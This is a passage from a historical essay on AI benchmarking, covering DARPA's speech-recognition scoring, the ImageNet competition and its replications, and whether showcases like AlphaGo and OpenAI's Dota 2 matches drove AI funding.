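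Methods passed between rivals, as Sears had wanted. BBN's researchers were surprised to find that their system worked best with a single pronunciation for each word, because the statistical model already captured the variations that linguists' rules were meant to describe. Schwartz and colleagues write that Sphinx improved dramatically once Carnegie Mellon took their advice and removed its alternative pronunciations. Without a common score, neither laboratory could easily have shown that using less linguistic knowledge gave better results.

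The early rounds also included sessions that were more like public demonstrations. In March 1987 three visitors went to each laboratory and read 30 sentences aloud. Two of them waited for the machine to recognise each sentence before reading the next, and it got through three to five in half an hour. Pallett noted how much work these sessions took, and the organisers dropped them in 1988. Observers would have noticed how slow the systems were, but speed did not affect the accuracy score.

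### What the score counts

A scoring program lines up the system's transcript with the correct one and looks for three kinds of mistake. A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra word. With *S*, *D* and *I* for the number of each, and *N* for the number of words actually spoken,

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

Suppose an officer says "show all ships not in the Persian Gulf" and two systems transcribe it. The sentence has eight words, about the average length in the DARPA tests.

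| System | Transcript | *S* | *D* | *I* | Word error rate | Words correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | show all ships **now** in the Persian Gulf | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 = 12.5% | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| B | show **me** all **the** ships not in Persian Gulf | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3/8 = 37.5% | 7/8 = 87.5% |

System A has a third of System B's error rate, yet it gives the officer exactly the wrong ships, while B's clumsy version keeps the meaning. This happens because the error rate counts every word equally, whether it is "not" or "the".

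The last column shows a different problem. In March 1987 the laboratories had to report the percentage of sentences that were entirely correct and the percentage that contained each kind of mistake, but for individual words they had to report only the percentage correct. That percentage doesn't count extra words as errors, so A and B tie. The full error rate does, so it can exceed 100%. Based on figures that Pallett gives as typical of October 1987, it was about 6.5% for the best results and about 155% for the worst, which came from systems running without a grammar.

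Even the full count could mislead when most of a transcript was wrong. The scoring program matched the transcript to the correct words by choosing the alignment with the lowest total penalty, so it counted many missing and extra words as substitutions. Pallett cites a simulation in which systems dropped 26.9% of the words but the program reported 0.16%. The bias was small for accurate systems.

The list of sentences was a more serious limitation. Without a grammar, a system had to consider about 1,000 possible words at every step. The grammar DARPA required for one part of the 1988 test reduced the choice to the equivalent of about 60. But when researchers recorded new sentences at a navy laboratory, Schwartz and colleagues found that this grammar did not cover most of them. A low error rate on the official list was therefore weak evidence that a sailor could talk to the machine. A guest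 expert at the 1986 workshop had warned that a speaker can always make a system fail, sometimes without trying.

### What researchers gave up

Koch and Peterson argue that scoring revived funding because it let officials see progress without understanding the research. Researchers had also never agreed on what intelligence was, or on whether a good theory should resemble the brain, the mind or formal logic. With scoring, they needed to agree only on which system made fewer mistakes.

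In return, researchers lost much of their independence. DARPA now chose the problems, divided them into tasks and invited company laboratories to compete with universities. One speech researcher complained to the linguist Mark Liberman that it was "like being in first grade again". Accuracy came first in the DARPA tests, whereas most sciences weigh it against other virtues, such as simplicity and explanatory power, and judge work slowly through peer review and citation.

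Koch and Peterson present the scheme as a response to the collapse of AI funding in the late 1980s, but Sears made his proposal in 1985, when by their own account DARPA was putting a billion dollars into a new computing initiative. Pierce's lasting damage to speech research explains the timing better than a general crisis in AI does. It is also uncertain who deserves credit for the scheme. Most histories credit Charles Wayne, who came to DARPA from the National Security Agency, but Sears was still running the programme at the March 1987 workshop.

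Scoring then spread beyond speech. Researchers in information retrieval and computer vision set up competitions, and in 1993 Bell Labs released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that became one of the most famous benchmarks in the field. Eventually a paper usually needed a record score to get into the leading conferences. Even so, researchers kept working on several families of methods through the 1990s and 2000s, including decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks. Many papers plotted accuracy against the amount of training data, which favored methods that could learn from little data. In Koch and Peterson's publication data, neural networks pull ahead of the other methods only after 2012.

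Researchers competed for scores for about 25 years before they converged on one method, so scoring alone cannot explain the convergence. But Koch and Peterson's data cover methods, and a field may try many methods on a narrow range of tasks. The data therefore cannot show which abilities researchers stopped studying because nobody had a score for them.

### The case for scoring

In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, the language researcher Kenneth Church (2017) argues that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. He calls the emphasis on evaluation "glamour-and-deceit-proof". A speaker's charm has no effect on a scoring program, and researchers can't pick the examples that suit their system when somebody else holds the test data.

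An earlier episode shows how much this protection could matter. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people at the start of the 1960s and stored them on punched cards. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters, but it recognised only 19.6% of those on the Bell Labs cards. Part of the gap may reflect differences in the handwriting, but nobody could have discovered the gap while each laboratory tested only on its own data. Bledsoe later trained the method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, probably the first time anyone had divided a dataset this way.

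Liberman and Wayne looked back on the DARPA work in *Human Language Technology* (2020). According to the summary in the magazine of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, they attribute the breakthroughs to demanding numerical goals, strong funding over several years and the common task method, which was efficient and easy to administer. They also mention larger datasets and faster computers. Wayne had helped to create the programme he was assessing, and because so many things improved at once, it is hard to say how much the scoring contributed.

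Liberman also argues that a scheme designed to guard against fraud sped up communication and made it easier for newcomers to enter the field. There is good support for this. Feigenbaum recalled that under the old system it helped to have been a student of one of a few famous professors. Under the new one, engineers whom linguists had looked down on could win by making fewer mistakes, and some laboratories joined the tests without DARPA money. The statistician David Donoho credits the common task framework with much of machine learning's success and complains that academic statisticians paid it too little attention.

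These arguments show that scoring protected funders from false claims about a task, but not from choosing the wrong task. Orr and Kang quote a sceptical reply from the time, "You can not turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure". Church (2018) later made a similar complaint about established metrics in another *Emerging trends* column, writing that users care more about a pleasant experience when they open the box than about small improvements in word error rate.

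### From test to sport

Orr and Kang compare a benchmark dataset to a basketball court. Because every court has the same lines, a win in Toronto means the same as a win in New Orleans. In their historical account, Highleyman's cards created a community of researchers who could compare results, DARPA gave them official standards, and the Netflix Prize turned comparison into open competition.

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' ratings of films 10% more accurately than its own system. It gave entrants about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, and held back others to test their predictions. Netflix scored entries by root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. About 40,000 teams entered, including academics, students and hobbyists, and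 some entrants were refreshing the public leaderboard in the final hours.

A team led by researchers at AT&T passed the 10% mark in June 2009 and later won. Netflix never used the team's entry, which combined 104 algorithms. Two of the company's engineers explained that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Netflix had also begun streaming films in 2007, so it could see what people watched, paused and abandoned, and had less need to predict their star ratings.

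Orr and Kang rightly treat this as a warning about leaderboards. The contest still had some practical value, though. The same engineers wrote that Netflix adopted two methods from an entry that had won an interim prize in 2007. The company got much of the practical benefit early, and the last two years went mostly into reaching a target that mattered more to the contestants than to Netflix's customers.

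### Two audiences

The Netflix Prize had a hidden test set, like the DARPA trials, and a large cash prize and worldwide publicity, like a chess match. Such trials and matches are easy to confuse because both reward *legibility*, meaning that outsiders can tell at a glance who did better, and so both favour tasks with a definite answer. However, they serve different groups of outsiders, who want different things.

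A programme manager wants to compare the scores of several laboratories, not just the winner's, and repeat the test next year to find out whether the money is doing any good. A drop in the error rate from 6% to 5% is useful to the manager, but few people would have paid $25 to hear a test of 300 sentences about fleet management. The public and the press want a famous opponent and a result, which a single match can provide.

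For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used AI benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Academics generally thought public benchmarks were good enough to track research progress, but people in product development and policy often found them inadequate for real decisions. A low score could stop a company from releasing a model, but a high score did not guarantee its release.

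The dates also suggest that AI researchers did not adopt scoring because of famous matches. Highleyman was mailing copies of his data to other laboratories in 1963, and DARPA was scoring speech systems ten years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. When Tony Marsland told the 1991 chess panel that translation researchers should hold competitive tests, speech researchers had been holding them for four years. They had no champion to beat and no audience beyond their funder and one another. DARPA began holding public contests much later, with its desert races for driverless vehicles.

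## What did the ImageNet competition change?

The ImageNet competition began as a test for specialists and followed the same common task framework as DARPA's speech trials. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' own account, lists 11 teams in 2010, four in 2011 and six in 2012. A neural network won the 2012 contest by almost ten percentage points, and 24 teams entered in 2013 and 36 in 2014.

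### A million labelled photographs

ImageNet's creators set out to collect pictures for most of the nouns in English. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree, so that a whippet is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. For each category, they searched several image search engines using English terms and their translations into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

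Many of the results were irrelevant, so the team paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to check them. Each worker saw a set of pictures and a definition of, say, "Burmese cat", and selected the pictures that matched. At least ten people voted on a first sample from each category, and the team used their votes to decide how much agreement to require for the rest. A picture of a cat needed far fewer votes than a picture of a Burmese cat. Koch and Peterson note that the website allowed researchers to pay less than the minimum wage, which some researchers later regretted, and that no university could otherwise have afforded the work.

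By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories. The competition used 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million pictures for training and, from 2011, another 100,000 for testing. It followed the example of PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest that had started in 2005 and had 20 categories and about 20,000 pictures in 2010. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test pictures by hand, they found five wrong labels.

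Few of ImageNet's labels were wrong, but a correct label can still describe a picture poorly. Tsipras et al. (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, found that the way the ImageNet team collected its data systematically misaligned the benchmark with the real task it was supposed to represent.

### Five guesses per picture

Each picture in the competition had one label, even if it showed several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and nothing in the picture shows which of the two the label names. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses and counted the picture as correct if any of them matched the label.

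| Program | Guesses, most confident first | First guess only | Any of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | apple, strawberry, fig, lemon, bowl | wrong | right |
| B | apple, pear, orange, lemon, fig | wrong | wrong |

Program B has named something that really is in the picture, but it gets no credit. For a test of *N* pictures, let *d*<sub>*ij*</sub> be 0 if guess *j* for picture *i* matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. Then

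top-5 error = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> min<sub>*j*</sub> *d*<sub>*ij*</sub>.

The minimum is 0 if any guess is right, so the formula gives the top-5 error, the share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong. The organisers also tried two other measures. One counted only the first guess, and the other penalised a program less for confusing two breeds of dog than for mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three ranked the entrants in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

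| Year | Winner | Winner's top-5 error | Runner-up's top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs, with two universities | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | 7.3% |

These figures are for programs trained only on the pictures that the organisers supplied. In 2015 a network called ResNet won with an error of 3.57%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the winning error as about 3% in 2016 and 2.25% in 2017. It also reports that entries across all the competition's tasks rose from 29 in 2012 to 81 in 2013 and peaked at 172 in 2016.

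### What AlexNet did

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, the network that won in 2012. Its main rivals first took hand-designed measurements, such as the direction of edges in small patches of the picture, then combined them into a long list of numbers and trained a fairly simple classifier on the list.

AlexNet learned what to measure in a picture from the colours of its pixels. Its first five layers slide small filters across the picture, so a filter that responds to an edge or a patch of fur can detect it anywhere. Three more layers combine the results into a score for each of the 1,000 categories. During training, the computer compares these scores with the correct label, calculates how much each of the network's 60 million adjustable numbers contributed to the error, and changes each one slightly to reduce it. It repeats this process many times for all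 1.2 million pictures.

Koch and Peterson call the design nearly identical to a network that Yann LeCun had built in 1989, which had about 10,000 adjustable numbers. A much larger version had since become affordable to train on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games. Ordinary processors did most of their calculations one after another, and custom parallel chips cost too much. Graphics chips carry out many simple calculations at once, and training a network consists mostly of multiplications that can be done at the same time. Andrew Ng and his students had shown a few years earlier that these chips greatly sped up training. Rival methods gained much less from the new chips or from extra pictures.

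AlexNet's error was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. The more familiar figure of about 15% comes from a version that the Toronto team trained on additional ImageNet pictures. The 9.8-point gap means that AlexNet got about 9,800 more of the 100,000 test pictures right. A clear win was not new, since the winners of 2010 and 2011 had also led by more than five points.

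The best of the other teams' results in 2012, Tokyo's 26.2% error, was slightly worse than the 25.8% that had won the year before, so without AlexNet the contest would have recorded no progress. The two years' tests were not identical, because the organisers had replaced 90 categories with breeds of dog. But AlexNet also did well on the 2010 test, which NEC had won with an error of 28.2%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the original paper, reports an error of 17.0% on that test.

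### Hires, purchases and budgets

Koch and Peterson describe a rush by technology companies to hire the leading researchers. Google founded the Google Brain laboratory in 2011 and recruited Ng and Hinton to run it. In 2013 Facebook hired LeCun to start its own laboratory, and in 2014 Google bought DeepMind.

The dates only partly support the idea that the competition attracted funding. Google Brain existed a year before AlexNet won, so Google was already interested in neural networks. Hinton joined Google after the win, and Facebook opened its laboratory later too, which fits the idea that the result raised the price of expertise. DeepMind was known for programs that learned to play video games, so Google's purchase of it shows an interest in deep learning more than in labelling photographs.

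Koch and Peterson report that in 2022 the American government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta (formerly Facebook) together spent at least $20 billion. By then, ten years after AlexNet, the companies had many other reasons to spend. The competition probably influenced whom they hired in 2013, but there is little evidence that it determined how much they spent in 2022.

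Koch and Peterson also argue that the need for data and computing power moved control of the field from governments and universities to a few companies. They quote Kenneth Church, who once ran language research at the Chinese company Baidu, as saying "NIST no longer matters". NIST is the current name of the government bureau that ran DARPA's speech tests. However, companies were involved in the ImageNet competition from the start. NEC and Xerox won the first two contests, and Toronto was the only university to win one of the first five on its own.

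### The turn to neural networks

Koch and Peterson collected 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI venues. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords linked to five approaches, then used a statistical model to estimate the rate at which papers on each approach appeared and when that rate changed. Papers on neural networks increased sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed flat.

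Researchers kept publishing on the older methods about as often as before, although those papers made up a shrinking share of a growing field. Koch and Peterson's claim that the other methods "effectively faded away" is therefore too strong. Some of the rise in deep learning keywords may also reflect a change of label, since researchers had good reason to put "deep learning" in their titles after 2012, but a shift this abrupt is hard to explain by labels alone.

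Evidence about datasets bears more directly on what researchers chose to measure. According to Koch and Peterson, a 2021 study by Koch and other colleagues found that companies and elite universities produced most of the benchmarks used across the field. If those institutions chose to collect labelled photographs, many people elsewhere would have ended up working on them too.

### Did the competition cause the shift?

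The best evidence that the competition changed the field comes from its entrants. Most of the 2013 entries used deep neural networks like AlexNet, and by 2014 almost all did. The University of Oxford's vision group came third in 2012 with hand-designed measurements and an error of 27.0%. Two years later it came second with a neural network of up to 19 layers and an error of 7.3%. These researchers were experts in the older method and probably wouldn't have dropped it so quickly if they had not just lost to a neural network on the same test.

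On the other side, Koch and Peterson point to similar trends on other image datasets and in language research, and cite neural network research on handwriting from 2008. AlexNet was not the first network to use graphics chips or large datasets. The jump in publications came very soon after the October 2012 results, so some of the papers published in 2013 must have been under way already. *Academic competitions* (2023) takes a middle position, concluding that the challenge was a catalyst and test bed for the new techniques but did not provoke them.

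AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers and needed far more training examples than PASCAL's 20,000 pictures. ImageNet's pictures helped make AlexNet work, and they would have been just as useful without an annual competition. The competition added neutral judging and a direct comparison with the best rival methods. Neural networks would probably have come to dominate computer vision anyway, but the competition seems to have made it happen sooner.

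Comparing vision conferences with language conferences would be a better test. If the contest caused the shift, papers on neural networks should have surged at vision conferences first and at language conferences later. Koch and Peterson combine all 14 venues, so their curve can't show whether that happened.

The 2012 ImageNet contest had no human opponent and only six teams, so publicity cannot have caused the first researchers to switch to deep learning. The contest became a showcase later, when people retold it as the start of the deep learning era. This supports the view that a scored test can redirect a field without a public spectacle.

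The organisers widened the task over the years. They asked programs to locate an object as well as name it from 2011, to find every object in a picture from 2013, and to do the same in video from 2015. Only two teams attempted the location task in its first year. All of these tasks still tested recognition. ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc* (2017) called that year's contest the last, and the workshop that accompanied it was also meant to cover unsolved problems such as "cognitive vision" and vision for robots. The tasks moved to Kaggle, a website that hosts competitions, nine days after the results came out, according to a notice from ImageNet (2017).

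### The same test with new pictures

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls benchmarks the dominant way of evaluating machine learning models. By 2017, researchers had been testing their models on the same ImageNet pictures for years. The competition kept its test labels secret, but most published papers reported results on a separate set of 50,000 pictures with public labels. Researchers could adjust a model until it did well on those particular pictures, and its score would then overstate its ability.

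*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked for this by building the test again. The researchers collected new pictures from about the same period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that the original team had used. They gave Mechanical Turk workers similar instructions and chose 10,000 pictures for the new test. They also made a 2,000-picture test for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny images in ten categories. They then ran existing programs on both new tests without retraining them.

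Every program's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. These are some of the ImageNet results, counting only each program's first guess.

| Program | Accuracy on old pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
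| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Hand-designed features | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

With five guesses, the best program's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The 2013 winner had scored 89% on that year's test, so the drop equaled about five years of progress.

The order of the programs hardly changed, and a straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

By this formula, a program that improved from 70% to 80% on the old pictures would improve from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new ones, a gain of 11.1 points. Later programs thus gained slightly more on the new test than on the old one, when they should have gained less if researchers had been fitting their programs to the old pictures. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reusing the test had inflated every program's score by about the same amount, but the improvements from one program to the next were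 real.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" concluded that the pictures in its new test were probably slightly harder than the originals. To see how much the choice of pictures mattered, the researchers made three versions of the new test, all with correct labels, that differed in how many workers, on average, had picked each image as an example of its category. Compared with the old test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version closest to the original, 3.2 points lower on a second, and 2.1 points higher on a third, which used the pictures that workers had chosen most often. The choice of pictures therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest networks developed after AlexNet.

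ResNet's 3.57% error rate in 2015 beat a human rate of 5.1%, but the human figure came from one person, so it is risky to say that machines overtook people that year. Russakovsky and colleagues had two people label test pictures by choosing from a list of all 1,000 categories. The first practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 with an error rate of 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. The second practised on only 100 and had an error rate of 12%. More than a third of the first person's mistakes were confusions between similar animals, such as breeds of dog. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors occurred because the object was small or thin, but none of the first person's did. The comparison depended heavily on how many dog breeds the organisers had included and how long the person had studied them.

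### Can a ranking be right if the test is too narrow?

Raji and colleagues object to what people claimed the scores meant. They compare benchmarks for "general" vision or language to a museum in a *Sesame Street* storybook that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through odd collections such as "The Carrot Room", opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. They argue that researchers similarly assembled benchmark tasks largely from whatever material was easy to get, without a theory of vision to guide the choice.

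ImageNet's creators encouraged a broad reading of what it measured. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, later called the project an "attempt to map the entire world of objects", and other researchers cited better scores as progress towards general-purpose AI. Raji and colleagues point out that DARPA had designed its common tasks for specific practical jobs. Once researchers used the same format to claim general ability, they brought back the "glamour and deceit" that scoring was supposed to prevent.

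The computer scientist Moritz Hardt offers the fullest defence of benchmarks while accepting most of the complaints. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists the charges that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and distort the picture of ability, especially in comparisons with people. In an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt agrees that the criticisms are true and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians had advised locking test data away, but researchers put it on the internet for anyone to use, and the rankings still held up. In Hardt's view, the useful result of a benchmark is its ranking of the programs, because accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets.

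Hardt can also cite a more demanding test than Recht's. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) used noisy pictures from the web to build a dataset as large as ImageNet but as different from it as they could make it. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in exactly the same order as they had on ImageNet. An engineer who had chosen a network by its ImageNet score would therefore also have chosen well for quite different pictures.

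This answers the charge that researchers were only learning the quirks of one dataset, but not the criticism from Raji and colleagues. Like ImageNet, ImageNot tests how well programs sort pictures into categories, so it can't show whether the best classifier would help a robot find its way around a kitchen. A ranking also doesn't show how good the best program is, which people need to know when deciding whether to rely on it. Both sides could be right, since Hardt defends benchmarks as a way to choose between methods, while Raji and colleagues attack them as a measure of general ability.

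Hardt also doubts that the old stability extends to language models, which developers train on huge amounts of internet text and compare on many tasks at once. A weaker model may score higher because its training data happened to include more material like the test. Hardt suggests giving every model the same practice material before testing it. When many tasks are combined into one ranking, adding a weak model can also change which of the leading models comes first, a problem familiar from voting systems.

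## Did victories in Go, Dota and driverless races bring in money?

AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 had hundreds of millions of viewers, unlike the 2012 ImageNet contest. Two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced new AI funding. If famous matches increase public funding for AI, the effect should be easiest to see here. But governments often announce old money together with new, and the plan may have been in preparation before the match.

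### South Korea's trillion won

President Park Geun-hye promised to invest 1 trillion won in AI by 2020, about $863 million at the exchange rate used in *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023). Park said that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught the country the importance of AI "before it is too late". Politicians rarely name the cause of a spending decision so plainly, although any president has reason to link a new plan to a topic in the news.

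The government had already budgeted 138.8 billion won for AI in 2016. If the trillion included that year's budget, the amount left for each of the next four years was

(1,000 − 138.8) / 4 = 215.3 billion won,

or about 55% more than in 2016. Keeping the budget at its 2016 level for all five years would have cost 694 billion won, so only about 306 billion of the trillion was an increase. Spread over four years, that is about 77 billion won a year, or 0.4% of a government research budget of roughly 19 trillion. Even this calculation assumes that AI spending would otherwise have stayed flat, which is unlikely. McFaul and colleagues found that investment in private Korean AI companies had risen almost every year since 2014.

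The plan centred on a research institute backed by Samsung, LG, Hyundai and other companies. Gizmodo Australia noted at the time that the institute was reportedly already in the works, so the match may have brought the announcement forward but probably wasn't the reason for the institute. According to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*, the science ministry said the companies would set it up and the government would then pay for its core research projects.

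In 2016 the Korean government was spending little on the kind of AI behind AlphaGo. Lee Dong-wook, an analyst at the state institute that evaluates Korean research spending, broke down that year's AI budget by field. The largest share, 44.5%, went to "foundation" technologies, mainly brain science. Another 33.4% went to core AI, where reasoning and computer vision received a lot and machine learning very little. Officials had presumably settled most of this budget before the match, so these shares are a baseline for judging the response. The same analysis mentions reports that existing projects had simply been relabeled as AI, which is a reason to distrust any later total.

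Later Korean governments kept promising more. A 2018 strategy set aside 2.2 trillion won over five years, and McFaul and colleagues describe a 2019 national AI strategy, a programme to collect public data for training AI systems, and government-funded graduate courses in AI at ten universities. These plans show the direction of policy, though not what officials actually spent. Data and graduate courses are useful for almost any kind of AI, so if AlphaGo led Korea to budget more for AI, it doesn't seem to have limited the money to games or other bounded tasks.

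The results came more slowly than the publicity. *Now it's personal*, a later South China Morning Post report on the country's response, described a culture full of AI hype where, according to analysts, innovators were far behind those in China and the United States.

### China's "Sputnik moment"

In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee compares AlphaGo's effect on China to the effect on America of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, which frightened Americans into founding NASA and paying for more science teaching. He writes that more than 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, after which the country "plunged into an artificial intelligence fever". In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie. Less than two months later, China's central government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese venture capitalists supplied 48% of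 the world's AI venture funding in 2017.

Kai-Fu Lee runs a venture capital fund in Beijing and had an interest in the boom, but other observers gave similar accounts. Gregory Allen's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* dated the Sputnik moment to the 2016 match and reported that many leading Chinese computer scientists had attended AlphaGo's matches in person. When the plan came out, Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* repeated the Sputnik comparison from the *New York Times*. The newspaper's sources were two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI and so were closer to the decision than an investor. They said that Lee Sedol's defeat had deeply affected politicians.

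The match against Ke Jie cannot have prompted the plan, because China's science minister, Wan Gang, told reporters in March 2017, two months before the match, that officials were already drafting it. Axios also points out that Beijing blocked live coverage of the match, so the government was hardly using it to win support for new spending.

The 2016 match is a more plausible cause, but Chinese officials were already interested in AI. In July 2015 the government listed AI among 11 priorities in its "Internet Plus" policy for modernising industry. Several Chinese ministries issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, two months after the match, according to a timeline by SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute. Ministries seldom agree on such a plan that quickly, so they had probably started work on it before the match.

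According to the same timeline, the White House published two reports on AI in October 2016 and a third in December. Kai-Fu Lee himself says most Americans barely noticed AlphaGo's match. Since the US government was writing AI plans that year anyway, both it and the Chinese government may have been reacting to the progress of deep learning in general. The American reports may also have spurred China, since they came out nine months before its plan and, according to Axios, put unclassified federal spending on AI research at about $1 billion a year.

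Allen mentions another precedent that weakens the case that AlphaGo prompted China's AI funding. In 2014 China adopted a plan for its semiconductor industry and eventually allocated $150 billion to it over ten years, though no comparable public defeat had come before it. The government was used to choosing technologies and funding them heavily, and it would probably have funded AI without AlphaGo.

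The size of the response is also uncertain. Allen wrote in late 2017 that Beijing had announced no total for the AI plan but that the figure was clearly in the billions. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated that the Chinese government had spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018, well below the tens of billions that some American officials had quoted. AlphaGo seems to have made AI more urgent for Chinese politicians, but nobody knows how much of the money depended on it.

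### OpenAI's bill for Dota 2

On 21 July 2017 Elon Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI, forwarded a newspaper article about the Chinese plan to two colleagues and called it "maybe another reason to change course". They were discussing whether OpenAI should remain a nonprofit. Three weeks later OpenAI's program beat a professional player at the video game Dota 2, and that night Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. Because these emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company, readers can follow a showcase and a funding decision almost day by day.

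In a normal game of Dota 2, two teams of five players choose characters, called heroes, from more than 100 options and try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI's matches were simpler. In August 2017, its program played one-on-one against Danil "Dendi" Ishutin at The International, the game's world championship in Seattle. Both sides used the same hero, and a player could win by killing the opponent twice or destroying one tower. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had reported that people could still beat the program "by playing weirdly".

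The five-player version, OpenAI Five, also played a restricted game. In its first public matches in 2018, teams could choose from 18 heroes. In December that year Sam Altman, another founder, told Musk that OpenAI planned a final tournament "on an unrestricted game". When OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019, the match was still limited to 17 heroes and excluded items that let one player control several characters at once.

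| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | Microsoft offers OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million |
| 12 June 2017 | Sutskever says OpenAI needs ten times as many graphics chips within two months |
| 13 July 2017 | Musk and Greg Brockman, another founder, discuss how to stage the Dota match and whether OpenAI should stay a nonprofit |
| 11 August 2017 | The program beats Ishutin |
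| August 2017 | Microsoft finds the next phase of the Dota project too expensive |
| 20 September 2017 | Talks with Musk about a for-profit company collapse |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces a company with a cap on investors' profits |
| April 2019 | OpenAI Five beats OG |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion |

In a statement about the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017, months before the win, that it would need billions of dollars. The company wrote this to defend itself in court, but the emails mostly support it. On 12 July 2017, Sutskever estimated that human-level AI might need up to $10 billion of hardware. The next day, Brockman reported Musk's view that a nonprofit "may not be the right one now". He added that they had agreed to announce the Dota result around the championship, and that Musk wanted the program to play the best member of the winning team.

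Witnesses at the 2026 trial remembered the order differently. AM 870 The Answer's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Sutskever saw the victory as the start of the discussion about a for-profit company. Altman testified that Musk wanted to find "way more capital" immediately after the win. A message from July 2017 is better evidence of when the discussion began than a memory nine years later. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on the rest of the dispute.

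The win seems to have added urgency. Musk asked for a meeting the next afternoon, and six weeks of hard bargaining followed. The negotiations failed because Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control, so the win led to no investment in 2017.

Developing the Dota system had a clearer effect on OpenAI's finances than the public match did. According to OpenAI's statement, the founders learned from the project that they needed far more computing power than they had expected. They would have learned this without a public match. Every experiment on the one-on-one version already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and Sutskever thought the full game would need experiments at least ten times as large.

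#### What Microsoft would pay for publicity

Microsoft had been selling OpenAI computing power at a steep discount since 2016. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes internal emails that show OpenAI paying $0.24 for an hour on a graphics chip, against a list price of $1.15. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million on the deal over three years, but OpenAI was using up the computing power twice as fast as planned.

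After the win, Altman asked Microsoft for much more computing, about $300 million worth at list prices, for the five-player project. He promised "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, was willing to treat a reasonable loss as a marketing expense because the association with Altman and Musk would help the company's cloud business. But the deal would have cost Microsoft about $150 million, which Zander called a "non-starter". The Xbox division considered a smaller request, for $35–50 million, but turned that down too.

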